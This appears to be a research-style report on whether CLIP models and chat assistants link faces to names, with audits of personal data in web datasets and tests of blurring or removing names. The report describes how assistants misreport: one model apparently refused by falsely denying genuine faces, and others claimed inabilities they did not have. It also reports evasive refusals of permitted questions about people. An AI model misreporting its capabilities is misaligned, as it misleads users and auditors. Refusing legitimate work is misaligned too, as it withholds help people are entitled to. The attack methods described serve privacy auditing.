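In recognition, the model is given a photograph of the face and only has to score the right name slightly above the others. If "a photo of Tamsin Orrelby" scores 0.262 and the best distractor scores 0.259, the model chooses her name. Choosing one name from 1,000 takes about as much information as the answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and choosing one from a million takes about twenty. A generator is given only the name and must produce the whole face, including the shape of the jaw and the distance between the eyes. A faint link between her name and her face might make the picture look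 slightly more like Orrelby, but most of the face would still come from what the generator has learned about women with similar names, so neither a friend nor face recognition software would recognise her.

The evidence fits this explanation. In the LAION-400M audit, the photograph attack found about three in five people with 25 to 50 mentions. By contrast, the Stable Diffusion models, which also trained on LAION data, typically needed hundreds of pictures of a person to produce a likeness. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ. Webster and Furon also started from photographs when they extracted thousands of names from CLIP models, so the models didn't have to produce a face.

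A generator may also fail to draw a person for reasons unrelated to how well known they are. Users of Flux have speculated that its developers rewrote the training captions or removed people's names. If so, the generator could draw a stranger when given a film star's name, even if an image-text model trained on the original captions recognised the star.

The same difference appears within CLIP. When each planted actor had 75 training photographs, the photograph attack found more than 95% of the members, but TUNI found only 64% on ViT-B/32. For most of the actors TUNI missed, the model must therefore have learned a link between name and face that a photograph could reveal but the name alone did not. People who want to know whether a model can name them need to test it with a photograph.

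## Who is in the training data, and how often

The Tamsin Orrelby example assumes three captioned pictures in the training data. The attack finds more people when the data contains more photographs of them with their names, so how well it works on people who aren't celebrities depends on how many such photographs of them are in the data. Searches of two public datasets, CommonPool and LAION-5B, give a partial answer.

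### A search of one pair in a thousand

Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, looked for personal information in CommonPool, a dataset of 12.8 billion image-text pairs. In April 2025, they downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million pairs (0.1%). One program extracted visible text from the images, and another, Presidio, flagged possible names, addresses and identity numbers in that text and in the captions. Presidio makes many mistakes, so the researchers checked flagged items by hand before counting them as personal information.

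Anything they counted in the full sample should be about a thousand times as common in the whole dataset. That works for a type of picture, but not for a particular person. Someone with *n* captioned pictures in CommonPool has a chance of

$$1-0.999^{\,n}$$

of appearing in the sample at all. The chance is 0.3% with three pictures, 5% with fifty and 63% with a thousand. Even if a name does appear once, the full dataset could plausibly mention it anywhere from 25 to 5,600 times (a 95% confidence interval). The audit can therefore show what kinds of people are in CommonPool, but it says almost nothing about how often someone like Orrelby is.

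In a subset of the dataset, Hong and colleagues searched the captions and the text in the images for about 48,000 names from Pantheon, a list of well-known people whose Wikipedia biographies exist in at least 15 languages. They report finding 45,829 of these names in about 113,000 samples, with Donald Trump mentioned more than twice as often as anyone else. This scales to about 113 million samples in the whole dataset, or roughly 2,500 for each name found. Most people on the list will have fewer, because the most famous raise the average.

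The two figures are hard to reconcile. If 113,000 mentions fell at random on 48,000 equally popular names, each name would get 2.35 on average, and about 9.5% of the names (*e*<sup>−2.35</sup>) would get none. That leaves around 43,400 names, and fewer if some are more popular than others. Either many samples mention several celebrities at once, as a film poster does, or the count of 45,829 names is too high. A sample that names a politician may also show a book cover, a chart or somebody else with the same name, rather than a portrait of the politician.

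Celebrities probably account for a minority of the names in CommonPool. Presidio flagged a name in 1.3 million captions, a tenth of the sample. Even if only one flag in five was correct, 260,000 captions would contain a name, more than twice the number of samples that mention anyone on the Pantheon list. Some of the remaining names would belong to historical figures or cartoon characters, but many could belong to people less famous than anyone on the list.

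### Faces, résumés and identity documents

By default, CommonPool's download software blurs the faces that a face detector has located, but users can turn the blurring off. Hong and colleagues checked for missed faces by running Amazon's face detection software on 100,000 random samples. It found faces in 1,445 images where the original detector had found none, and a manual check confirmed human faces in 854 of them. This rate suggests that between 100 and 119 million images in CommonPool contain a human face but get no blurring at all. Most of these faces are smaller than 400 pixels in area, or 20 by 20.

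Of the 854 images, 52 also had a name in the caption or in the picture, which suggests that about 6.7 million images in the full dataset have both an unblurred face and a name. A developer who turns off the blurring would have many more. The original detector found faces in a quarter of the samples, and about three-quarters of its detections were correct when CommonPool's creators tested it. If 6% of the images with correctly detected faces also include a name, CommonPool has around 150 million named faces. This estimate is rough because the larger, clearer faces that the detector finds may be named more often, and the name beside a face may be the photographer's.

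Some of these people are semi-private. Hong and colleagues searched the text in the images for terms such as "curriculum vitae" and found 3,770 samples, 3,634 of which they could still download. They removed templates, unreadable pages and other false matches, which left 805 résumés. They looked for each person online and kept a résumé only if a public profile or news article with the same name matched it on at least three details, such as city, job title and university. This left 168, which suggests that CommonPool contains between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people who can be traced in this way. Many of the 168 people worked in information technology, engineering, design or marketing, and six were doctoral students and five were professors.

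Résumés, however, are probably a poor source for CLIP to learn faces from. Many have no photograph, and those that do usually have it in a corner of the page, where it shrinks to a few dozen pixels across when a model reduces the page to 224 by 224 pixels. The name may also appear only in the image, not in the caption.

News photographs are more useful for training because their captions usually name the people in them. Hong and colleagues looked for samples that gave a person's full name together with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. They found 142, of which 139 showed a face, and the default blurring would have missed 20 of the 139. Many of the people were celebrities, but one was a high school student who had sent a photograph to a news site for an interview.

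The researchers also found passports, driving licences, credit cards and birth certificates, but did not estimate how many there are in the full dataset. They traced one document with a social security number to a social media account in the document holder's name. CommonPool's copy of the picture came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have kept it out of the dataset.

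Deleting a picture from the web after the crawl may not keep it out of training data. By April 2025, 21.4% of the image links in the sample no longer worked, although all had worked when CommonPool's creators assembled the dataset. Developers who downloaded the dataset early may still have those images, and the captions remain in the public index.

### Children's photographs in LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs, includes pictures of named people who are not public figures. Human Rights Watch (2024) found 170 photographs of Brazilian children in it, and Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 of Australian children. Some captions gave names, and one gave the full names of two boys, their ages (three and four), and the name of their preschool. The investigators found no other information about the boys online, so they may be a real case of people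 with a single captioned photograph.

Relatives, schools and hired photographers had posted many of the pictures for a small audience, and Human Rights Watch could not find them through an ordinary online search. One came from a YouTube video that its creator had kept out of search results. So if Orrelby looks herself up and finds three pictures, a training set may contain more pictures of her.

LAION-5B very likely contains more children than Human Rights Watch found, but the total can't be estimated by scaling up these findings. Human Rights Watch reviewed fewer than 5,850 image-text pairs, less than 0.0001% of the dataset. It must have looked for photographs of Australian children, because if the pairs it reviewed were typical, LAION-5B would contain at least 190 million such photographs, about seven for every person in Australia. It does not explain in its report how it chose the pairs.

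It is also unclear how many of the children a model could have learned to name. Human Rights Watch counts a child as named if the name is in the caption or the image's web address, but CLIP trains only on the image and the caption. A name that appears only in the address may help a stranger use the dataset to trace a child, but CLIP can't learn to link that name to the child's face.

The dataset was already offline when these reports appeared. LAION (2024), the German nonprofit that maintains it, had withdrawn it in December 2023 after a Stanford researcher found links to suspected child abuse images. LAION confirmed that the photographs from Brazil were in the dataset and promised to remove them, but argued that the best protection was for families to take such pictures off the web. Human Rights Watch (2024) told a United Nations committee that it had received no confirmation of the removal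 by 16 August. Two weeks later, LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.5 billion pairs. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) confirms that the reported photographs are no longer in it.

LAION lists 399 links from Human Rights Watch and says only some led to private information, though it removed every match as a precaution. Human Rights Watch counts 720 children. Neither organisation explains the difference, but one photograph can show several children, and the two totals may cover different batches of findings. The removal only affects models trained on the new version of the dataset.

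### How "celebrity" came to include journalists

Some people are neither famous nor fully private, because their work puts their names and faces online. Microsoft included many of them as celebrities in its MS-Celeb-1M dataset. In *MS-Celeb-1M*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2016) set researchers the task of recognising one million celebrities by their faces, and released 10 million images from the web as training data. One million is about twenty times the number of people on the Pantheon list, so the term "celebrity" had to cover people whom few would recognise in the street.

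Most of the people in the released images were British and American actors, but others were artists, activists, policy makers and academics, some of whom had publicly criticised face recognition. Fortune (2019) mentions journalists and privacy researchers who did not know they were included. Engadget (2019) reports that nobody asked the people in the dataset for consent, and quotes the *Financial Times* as calling some of them "arguably private individuals".

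Microsoft took the dataset offline in 2019, after Adam Harvey, a researcher in Berlin, drew attention to its contents. According to Fortune, Microsoft explained to the *Financial Times* that the site was for academic purposes and that the employee who ran it had left, though the timing suggests that the criticism played a part. Engadget notes that Harvey told the same newspaper the contents were still circulating.

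MS-Celeb-1M also gives a rough idea of how many pictures such people have. The released images covered about 100,000 people, with an average of 100 images each. Actors have more pictures than most people, so a typical academic or journalist probably had fewer. The researchers also tried to collect every image they could find of each person, while a general crawl picks up only some of them, and not always with the name in the caption. Between ten and a hundred captioned pictures seems a reasonable guess for someone with a public profile but no fame.

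### Whom researchers have tested

The people in the main studies of face-name links are nearly all public figures by some standard. Hintersdorf and colleagues tested actors and comedians, and Webster and Furon used VGGFace2, which has far more photographs of each person than most private people have online. Alper and colleagues included less famous people than the other studies did, but even their least-known subjects have Wikipedia pages. Their study also tested image generators rather than whether a model can name a face.

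Studies test the attack on famous people partly to protect private people. The attack also works best with many test photographs, and researchers need a name distinctive enough to search for in captions. Famous people meet both conditions, so a study would tend to favour them even without privacy concerns.

An experiment that predates the identity inference paper does not fill the gap. In the blog post *CLIPme if you can!*, Thies (2022) describes a program that finds the faces in a picture, crops each one and uses CLIP to choose the best match from a list of names. Thies presents it as a way to put names to "(famous) people", and Hintersdorf and colleagues describe it as a very limited example.

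### The number of pictures and their share of the data

The LAION-400M audit suggested that the number of a person's pictures matters more than their share of the training data. Setting it beside the experiment with planted identities, at similar success rates, gives a rough idea of how much each picture counts:

| Training data | Pictures or mentions of the person | Per million pairs | Members found |
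|---|---|---|---|
| 2.8 million pairs, planted | 1 | 0.36 | 24.9% |
| 2.8 million pairs, planted | 10 | 3.6 | about two in three |
| 400 million pairs, LAION-400M | 25 to 50 | 0.06 to 0.13 | about three in five |

The person's share of the data is about 30 to 60 times smaller in the third row than in the second, but the attack finds nearly as many members. Dataset size may still matter somewhat, because the attack needed 2.5 to 5 times as many mentions in LAION-400M to do about as well.

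Part of that difference comes from counting mentions instead of pictures. If 25 to 50 mentions mean only 15 to 30 pictures, as Verma and colleagues' count suggests, each picture in LAION-400M would count as a third to two-thirds of a picture in the planted experiment. Orrelby's three pictures would then count as one or two, giving her a 25% to 38% chance of detection, compared with 45% based on the planted experiment alone.

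This adjustment is only a plausible guess. It rests on two data points, one of which comes from about a dozen people, and the models used for them differ in quality as well as training data size. Hintersdorf and colleagues also conclude that models trained on LAION-400M leak information about people with fewer than 25 mentions, but those people were still actors or other public figures. Each picture may contribute even less to identification in datasets such as LAION-5B and CommonPool, which are many times larger.

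### How far the evidence reaches

The next table shows what these results imply for people at different levels of fame. The photograph counts are rough guesses, except in the second row, where they come from the LAION-400M captions.

| Person | Plausible number of captioned photographs | Evidence at that number | What remains extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film star or head of government | Thousands | Released models pick the right name for many such people from a list of a million | Little, except how often the attack is wrong about people with similar names or faces |
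| Actor or comedian known mainly in one country | 25 to 300 | The attack found about three in five people with 25 to 50 mentions, and more of those with a higher number | The false-positive rate, which the audit measured on only eight people |
| Journalist, activist or academic with a public profile | 10 to 100 | The attack found about two in three planted actors with 10 pictures and over 95% with 75 | Whether conference snapshots work as well as publicity portraits, and whether the rates hold in much larger datasets |
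| Local politician or amateur athlete | 1 to 10 | The attack found a quarter of planted actors with one picture and about two in three with ten | The same, and the number of pictures itself |
| Child in a named school photograph | 1 | The attack found a quarter of planted actors with one picture | Nearly everything, since children's faces also change quickly |
| Someone with no captioned photographs | 0 | The attack wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the actors left out of the planted data | The error rate for models that have learned from relatives and people with the same name |

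For semi-private people, who are mostly in the third and fourth rows, the evidence comes from actors in a small dataset. The true rates for models trained on web data could be lower, because an amateur athlete's pictures are often blurred or show a whole team. They could also be higher, because released models recognise what is in a picture much better than the small models in the planted experiment.

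Even a low rate could affect many people. Suppose five million people who are not famous each have a few captioned photographs in a web dataset, and a model links name and face for one in twenty of them. That would be 250,000 people, more than five times the number of names that Hong and colleagues found from the Pantheon list. A test on any one of the five million would still most likely be negative.

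Researchers could test this directly with volunteers, who can consent to the use of their photographs. Each volunteer would search LAION's captions for their own name and count the pictures that actually show them. They could then run the attack on their own computer with new snapshots and report only the result and the count. This would also make false positives easier to measure, because many private people should have no captioned photograph in the dataset.

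## What chat assistants can name and what they decline to name

A CLIP model scores every name a tester tries, so the tester can always see which name ranks highest. Chat assistants answer in words, and developers train many of them not to name people. If Tamsin Orrelby uploads a snapshot of herself and asks who it shows, an assistant may give no name because of that training or because its weights don't link her face to her name, and its reply may be the same in both cases.

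| | The assistant gives a name | The assistant gives no name |
|---|---|---|
| The weights contain the link | Usually the right name | A refusal that hides the link |
| The weights contain no link | An invented name | An admission of ignorance, or a refusal with nothing behind it |

A single reply without a name isn't enough to determine which row applies. That requires a comparison, for instance with the assistant's answers to a different kind of question or with a closely related model that does answer.

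### Ten guesses from one photograph

Webster and Furon, whose attack extracted thousands of names from CLIP models, also tested four conversational models from 2024. They showed each model one photograph per person for 4,000 people from VGGFace2 and collected about ten guesses at each name. They counted a guess as correct if it differed from the true name by at most one character.

| Model | True name among the guesses | Named correctly after a check with CLIP, at 95% precision |
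|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.5% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2-72B | 22.8% | 13.1% |
| Pixtral-12B | 8.4% | 4.9% |

GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Pixtral-12B declined plain requests to name the people in the pictures, but these trained refusals did not always hold. GPT-4o could produce the right name for about 2,100 of the 4,000 people, so its refusal to name someone did not mean it was unable to link the person's picture to their name. Webster and Furon describe their method as a baseline that they did not try to improve.

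The people in VGGFace2 are well known, so we can infer little from the rates about lesser-known people, such as a club rower. Developers have also since replaced the models tested. Newer models may have learned more or fewer names, and may refuse more reliably.

### Most of the guesses were wrong

The first column overstates how useful the guesses would be to someone trying to identify a stranger, because it allows ten guesses per person. GPT-4o produced roughly 40,000 names, of which about 2,100, or one in twenty, were right. Someone who does not already know the answer cannot tell which name is right.

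The other names were not random. A language model can complete a sentence about a person with any name that suits the apparent age, sex, ethnicity and profession, even if it has not learned the face. Some models guess more readily than others. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) tested what language models had learned about people, using written names rather than pictures. Some models often answered "unknown" for people they did not recognise, while others always wrote a confident biography. If models differ in the same way with faces, a model that offers a name for every photograph may recognise fewer people than one that often gives no name.

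Webster and Furon filtered out invented names by having a CLIP model score the guesses together with 10,000 other names. Suppose an assistant looks at Orrelby's photograph and proposes ten other rowers. If CLIP scores only those ten names, one of them has to come first, and the check confirms a wrong answer. If 10,000 more names were added and every name were equally likely to come first, one of the ten would do so only 0.1% of the time. The real chance is higher because the guesses were chosen to fit her face and the extra names were not. But a correct name that CLIP links strongly to the face will still outscore nearly all of the extra names, so a longer list removes many more wrong names than right ones. Webster and Furon got their best precision with the full 10,000.

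After this check, GPT-4o's guesses were correct for 22.3% of the people at 95% precision, with about 890 right names and 47 wrong ones.

The check also discarded more than half of the people whom GPT-4o had named correctly, but only about two-fifths of those named by each of the other models. This is probably because CLIP can confirm a name only if it has learned the face too. GPT-4o could probably identify many people whom CLIP could not, and the check rejected those correct names along with the made-up ones. The 22.3% therefore counts only people whom both models can identify. The share that GPT-4o can identify on its own lies between that figure and 52.5%, since a few of the correct names in ten guesses may have been luck.

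### A model that names almost nobody

A model can interpret pictures well and still recognize very few faces. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested InternVL3.5-14B, an openly available model, on four pictures each of 21 very famous men. It correctly named Barack Obama and Donald Trump in all four pictures and Cristiano Ronaldo in one, but named none of the other 18 men correctly in any picture.

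Of the model's 84 answers, 9 were right, 10 stated that it could not identify the person, and 65 gave a wrong name. This suggests that the model was unable to identify most of the people, since a model trained to withhold names would be expected to decline instead. Most of the wrong names suited the face, as would be expected if the model had learned what people with a given name tend to look like. For example, it gave the same Korean name for ten pictures of seven different Korean singers.

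The wording of the question probably increased the number of invented names, because the researchers asked for a name in a fixed sentence "with no other text", which left little room to admit ignorance. The pictures may also have made the task harder. For the main set of faces, the researchers used an image generator to turn one photograph of each man into four new pictures with different clothes and hairstyles, and the generated faces may differ from the original. However, other models could still recognise faces in that set. Qwen3-VL-2B, a much smaller model than InternVL3.5-14B, recognised ten of the set's 14 East Asian celebrities in at least one picture, while InternVL3.5-14B recognised none.

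InternVL3.5-14B can do well on other visual tasks. When Shahgir and colleagues asked it to match common shapes such as stars and circles across two images, it was right 90.9% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 25% for guessing. It did worse than Qwen3-VL-2B at matching parts of real objects, such as the pedals of two bicycles, so it is not a perfect example of a model that has strong vision but rarely names people. Developers may have left names out of its training captions, or later training may have weakened the links between names and faces. A model that scores well on general vision tests may therefore still be unable to name people, so a low naming rate does not show that it has learned to refuse.

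In the other models in the study, a link between a face and a name can affect answers that contain no name. Shahgir and colleagues asked the models to find a given face among four faces in a second picture. Qwen3-VL-2B was right 77.1% of the time for celebrities it could name and 41.1% for computer-generated strangers. For the larger Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 83.9% and 65.7%. Recognising a person seems to let a model match two faces by comparing names instead of features.

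Shahgir and colleagues also translated the models' intermediate calculations into words, a technique called the logit lens. For some celebrities, the words from Gemma-3-12B were highly informative about who the person was. An auditor with access to the weights might therefore find a link between an image and a person even in a model that never outputs the name. However, the researchers applied the technique to models that do answer, and did not show that it works on a model trained to refuse.

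### Famous photographs with the famous person removed

More recent models can name the right person without using the face. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited well-known photographs and film stills, replacing a public figure's face with a synthetic one in 132 of them. They then asked 36 models whether each picture was authentic.

Gemini 3.8 Flash mentioned the missing person by name in 74.2% of its answers, the openly available Kimi-K3 in 52.3%, and GPT-5.6 in 23.5%. When the researchers asked who was in the picture, the highest rate for any model was 72.7%. The names must have come from the rest of the scene. In one example, the model did not accept a synthetic face as John F. Kennedy's when shown only the face, but it inferred Kennedy from the full photograph and judged the picture genuine.

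A correct name for a famous photograph is weak evidence that an assistant links the face to the name, because it may have recognized the scene instead. This matters less for Webster and Furon's figures, because VGGFace2 pictures are loosely cropped heads that show little of the scene. It would matter a lot to a journalist who tested an assistant with a handful of news photographs.

Bao and colleagues also tested models on the faces alone. They cropped out the original face and its synthetic replacement, and asked whether each belonged to the named person. A model passed an item only if it answered yes for the original and no for the replacement. Random guessing would pass about 30 of the 119 items.

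| Model | Items passed, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81 |
| Kimi-K3 | 55 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 47 |

This resembles an identity inference attack with a single photograph and no distractor names. It is easier than naming a stranger because the question supplies the name, and a model could reject some of the synthetic faces because they don't look like people who usually have that name. Gemini's result is still good evidence that an assistant released in 2026 links many public figures' faces to their names. Kimi-K3's lower score doesn't mean it knows few faces, because the researchers had used it to choose other people for the benchmark, keeping only those whose portraits it could identify without a scene. Faces cut out of old photographs are probably harder to identify than portraits.

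GPT-5.6 answered no to 112 of the 119 genuine faces. Bao and colleagues interpret these answers as refusals rather than as evidence that the model recognises hardly anyone. If they are right, the model refused by giving a false answer, which is worse for the user than an open refusal because someone told "no" will reasonably conclude that the photograph shows someone else.

Another part of the same study supports the researchers' interpretation. When they put a different public figure's face into a photograph, GPT-5.6 called the picture fake 52.6% of the time, compared with 17.4% when they put in a synthetic face. Both edits leave a face that doesn't belong in the scene, so if GPT-5.6 recognised no faces, it should have flagged them about equally often. Across the models, the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the size of the edit and for traces that image-forgery detectors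 can pick up. GPT-5.6 therefore probably recognises some public figures, and its negative answers are a poor measure of how many.

InternVL3.5 also did badly here, with its 30-billion-parameter version naming the missing person in only 6.1% of answers. This fits the idea that it has learned few identities and few famous images. None of these tests included semi-private people, so they can't show whether a 2026 assistant has learned the face of someone like Orrelby.

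### How often assistants refuse

Published refusal rates mostly come from tests designed to measure something else. In *MMPB*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied whether assistants can adapt to a user's own household. They introduced a person through reference pictures or a written description, using a meaningless placeholder as the name, and then asked questions such as whether that person appeared in a new photograph. An assistant could answer by matching faces or reading carefully, without a stored name.

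The assistants often declined to answer questions about people even when the questions did not ask for a name. Up to 2,237 of 7,501 such questions (30%) drew evasive replies. Of the proprietary models tested, GPT-4o and two versions of Claude Sonnet gave such replies, and Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 Flash did not. These refusals reflect general caution about people in pictures and do not show whether a model has linked a face to a name.

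The number of refusals depends on how refusal is defined. Kim and colleagues searched for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I shouldn't", and they also counted "Unknown", which could be an honest admission of not knowing. They did not count replies in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet described the picture instead of answering. Claude 3.7 gave more of these replies than Claude 3.5, so its refusal count could fall even if it was no more willing to answer.

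*MultiPriv* (2025) measured refusals on a wider range of privacy questions, in English and Chinese, including some that required the model to re-identify a person. GPT-4o and GPT-5 refused at high rates on nearly all of them, while Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro refused at intermediate rates. Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model from Meta, refused fewer than 1% of the questions in every category. Again, these rates do not measure how often a model refuses to name a face.

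Benchmarks that report only accuracy can make a refusal look like a lack of skill. *FaceXBench* (Narayan, VS and Patel, 2025) contains 5,000 multiple-choice questions about faces, some of which ask for a celebrity's name. It counts a reply as wrong if no option can be extracted from it, even when the company's content moderation blocked the answer. GPT-4o scored 50.2% overall and Gemini 1.5 Pro 54.4%, but the models may have been able to answer some of the questions they were marked wrong on. Similarly, in Kim and colleagues' test, proprietary models scored 37.0% on questions about people's preferences, against 52.8% for open models, even though the proprietary models did well on general benchmarks.

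An assistant's statement that it can't identify people is not evidence that it can't. In tests by Kim and colleagues, InternVL2.5-78B, an older and larger relative of InternVL3.5, produced the reply "I can't identify or recognize people in images." A model learns to write such sentences from its training, and it can learn to write them just as easily about film stars it could name as about strangers. If a user asks for the reason, the assistant generates that answer in the same way, and may mention privacy, the law or a technical limit even when none of them is the cause.

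Comparing models gave Kim and colleagues better evidence than one model's description of itself. InternVL2.5-78B was the only open model they singled out for evasive replies, and the only one in its family that the public could use through a web-based chatbot. They suggest that this version may have additional safety filters. The explanation is unconfirmed, but researchers can investigate the difference between the systems.

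### The written rules

Company documents also often conflate refusal with inability. Anthropic's *Vision*, the developer guide to sending images to Claude, lists as a limitation that Claude "cannot be used to name people in images and refuses to do so". The guide's examples use Claude Opus 5.5, which dates this wording to autumn 2026. The entry makes no exception for public figures. It doesn't mention context clues, such as a name on a badge or in a caption, and refers readers to the company's usage policy.

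The rule has changed little. An older copy of Anthropic's documentation, whose examples use a June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had "identify (i.e., name)" where the newer guide has only "name". The company's 2024 usage policy, as quoted by Webster and Furon, was more detailed, saying that Claude "never identifies or names any humans in the image" and does not imply that it recognises them. An assistant that never implied recognition would respond to a celebrity's photograph exactly as it would to Orrelby's, so neither users nor auditors could tell from its refusals which faces it had learned.

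Amazon has a similar rule for its Nova models. According to *Image understanding limitations*, a page from Amazon's cloud computing division, AWS, the models do not support identifying or naming people in images, documents or videos, and "will refuse to perform such tasks". The lack of support could mean that the models have no stored identities, or only that Amazon doesn't offer naming as a feature. A model that had no links between faces and names would have less need for a rule about refusing. This rule, too, has no exemption for famous people.

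OpenAI has been more open about the fact that its model can identify people it declines to name. In July 2023, Biometric Update reported that the company did not feel ready to release face recognition to the public, partly because some jurisdictions require consent for the use of biometric data. One of its policy researchers had told the *New York Times* that GPT-4 could identify public figures, such as people with a Wikipedia page. Two years later, Webster and Furon still list OpenAI, along with Anthropic, among the companies that expressly prohibit identifying people and promise that their models will refuse.

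They also mention Google's reverse image search, which usually returned a notice that results for people are limited when given a picture of a face. Google's assistants were less consistent in the tests above. Gemini 1.5 Pro declined plain requests for a name, while the two Flash models answered Kim and colleagues' questions about people the user had introduced. The models may differ, or they may treat naming a stranger differently from recognising someone the user already knows.

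An assistant may not behave as its company's written rules intend. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, says, "Our production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", and adds that the public version may leave out some details. When Bao and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 whether a face belonged to a named person, it said no for nearly every genuine face. But in almost a quarter of its answers about edited photographs, it named a public figure who was not in the picture, although nobody had asked for a name.

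## Attempts to prevent or remove the link

Training a chat assistant to refuse to identify people leaves any face-name link in its weights. To target the link itself, developers can blur faces or remove names from captions before training, edit a finished model, or add noise to its outputs. A fair test of any of these methods has to measure both how much less often the model can name people and what other abilities it loses. Few published experiments measure both well.

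### Blurring faces before training

CommonPool's default blurring covers only a box around each detected face, so hair, clothing and background stay sharp. Webster and Furon ran their name extraction attack on CLIP models that the DataComp project had trained on pictures blurred this way. They used the same loose, tight and face-blurred versions of the VGGFace2 pictures that they had used on ViT-G-14, which was trained on unblurred faces. The table shows the share of people whose names they extracted at 95% precision.

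| Model | Faces blurred in training | Loose crop | Tight crop | Face heavily blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-G-14, LAION-2B | No | 44.78% | 25.91% | 0.03% |
| ViT-L-14, DataComp | Yes | 36.25% | 2.11% | 0.25% |
| ViT-B-16, DataComp | Yes | 6.14% | 6.14% | 0.51% |

A stranger's snapshot of Tamsin Orrelby would look most like a loose crop, and on loose crops, blurring the training data gave little protection to the people ViT-L-14 had learned. The size of the effect is uncertain because the same paper elsewhere gives ViT-L-14's result on loose crops as 24.92%, or 21.46% with a simpler decision rule, and Webster and Furon do not explain the difference. The two identical figures for ViT-B-16 could be a coincidence or a copying error.

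ViT-G-14 is also a larger model than ViT-L-14, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of blurring. Webster and Furon's main results include a closer comparison, between versions of the same architecture, ViT-H-14, trained on each dataset. Using all the photographs of each person, they extracted 38.6% of the names from the LAION-2B version and 29.8% from the DataComp version. With ten photographs, the figures were 30.0% and 25.3%. If blurring caused the whole difference, it prevented about 23% of the extractions in the first case and 16% in the second. But the datasets differ in other ways too, and at 99.5% precision Webster and Furon extracted far more names from the DataComp version (16.5% against 0.7%).

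The links may have survived because the detector missed some faces. *DataComp* checked 3,293 images by hand and found that the detector had caught every clearly visible face in 90.5% of the images that contained any. At that rate, a celebrity with 1,000 captioned pictures would still have about 95 unblurred ones, and 75 were enough for the identity inference attack to find nearly all the planted actors. Orrelby, with three pictures, would have about a 26% chance that at least one was left unblurred. However, most of the missed faces that Hong and colleagues found in CommonPool were tiny. If clear, unblurred faces were the main source of the links, ViT-L-14 should also have done better on tight crops.

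Hair and surroundings can't be enough for the model to recognise people, because extraction almost stopped when Webster and Furon blurred the face and left everything else in place. The DataComp model, ViT-L-14, does seem to depend much more than ViT-G-14 on what lies outside the face. When the researchers cropped the pictures tightly, ViT-L-14 kept only 6% of its success, while ViT-G-14 kept 58%.

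The model most likely uses both facial and non-facial features, as Webster and Furon conclude. They also conclude that the blurring was "probably too weak". A light blur removes the details of the eyes and mouth but leaves skin tone, a beard and the rough shape of the face, which may be enough to identify a well-known person when the hair is visible too. Tests on tight crops may also understate what the model learned from faces, since sharp close-ups would have been rare in its training data.

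*DataComp* measured what blurring cost by training models on the same filtered data with and without it:

| Filter used to select the data | ImageNet, unblurred | ImageNet, blurred | Average of 38 tasks, unblurred | Average of 38 tasks, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum CLIP score, English captions | 20.9% | 19.6% | 24.6% | 24.3% |
| Best 30% by CLIP score | 28.7% | 28.2% | 30.1% | 29.8% |

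The loss is small. The models in each pair differ only in the blurring, so they would be well suited to measuring how much blurring reduces the naming of people, but *DataComp* compares them only on the 38 general tasks, none of which tests naming.

The small loss of accuracy and the weak protection may have the same cause. *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet* (2021) hid the faces in test pictures in five ways and measured how much this reduced existing models' accuracy. Top-5 accuracy, the share of pictures for which the right category is among a model's five best guesses, fell by 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points on average. Blurring reduced it the least, and the study suggests this is because a blur leaves some information that a solid patch would cover. A solid patch over each face might therefore protect people better but reduce accuracy slightly more.

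Blurring faces probably harms image generators more than recognition models, as *DataComp* warns, because generators have to draw faces and not just recognise what is in a picture. In *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis* (2023), researchers retrained a generator called OASIS on pictures with blurred faces. Its FID, a measure of how far generated pictures depart from real ones, worsened by 1.8 on one dataset, 0.8 on another and 0.3 on a third. The generated pictures also matched the requested layout less well, by up to 5 points.

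### Taking names out of captions

A developer can also remove names from the captions instead of blurring the pictures, as Conceptual Captions did. In Tamsin Orrelby's caption, a word such as "athlete" would replace her name. The text encoder then never receives her name with her picture, so training does not teach the model to link the two.

The experiment with planted identities provides some indirect evidence that replacing names in captions with generic words prevents the link. Hintersdorf and colleagues chose actors who appeared rarely, if at all, in Conceptual Captions, so some of the 100 they did not plant may have been pictured in the training data with the caption "actor". Fewer than 2% of those 100 tested positive. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers had counted how many of them appeared in the training images.

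The remaining words can still identify someone. Suppose Orrelby lives in a county of a million people, half of them women. If one woman in 2,000 races rowing boats, that leaves 250 women, and if one in fifty of those belongs to Orrelby's club, that leaves five. Only one of the five won the single sculls that year. A model could link Orrelby's face with "winner of the single sculls" and the regatta's name, and anyone who got that description from the model could find her name on the results page. An occupation alone is enough when only one person in a place holds it, such as mayor or head teacher.

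Usernames are a greater risk than ordinary names because each usually belongs to one person, who may use it on several sites. Software that looks for ordinary names may miss a username such as "sculls_tamsin". It will also miss some ordinary names, particularly those that are also words, such as Rose or Will. Text in the picture itself, such as a name on a screen at a medal ceremony, remains unless the developer also processes the images.

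To test this protection properly, an auditor would need to run the identity inference attack with descriptions in place of names. The candidates could be "winner of the single sculls" at each of 1,000 regattas. If the model consistently matched Orrelby's face to the right regatta, it would have learned to identify her without her name.

The effect of removing names on a model's usefulness is unknown. The models trained on Conceptual Captions are weak, but they were trained on only 2.8 million pairs, and Hintersdorf and colleagues did not train a version with all the original names for comparison. A news archive could not use a model trained without names to search for pictures of a head of government. A filter that removes too much could also make the model worse at recognizing other things, since many names of people are also names of cities, cars and paintings.

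### Redirecting a name or a face

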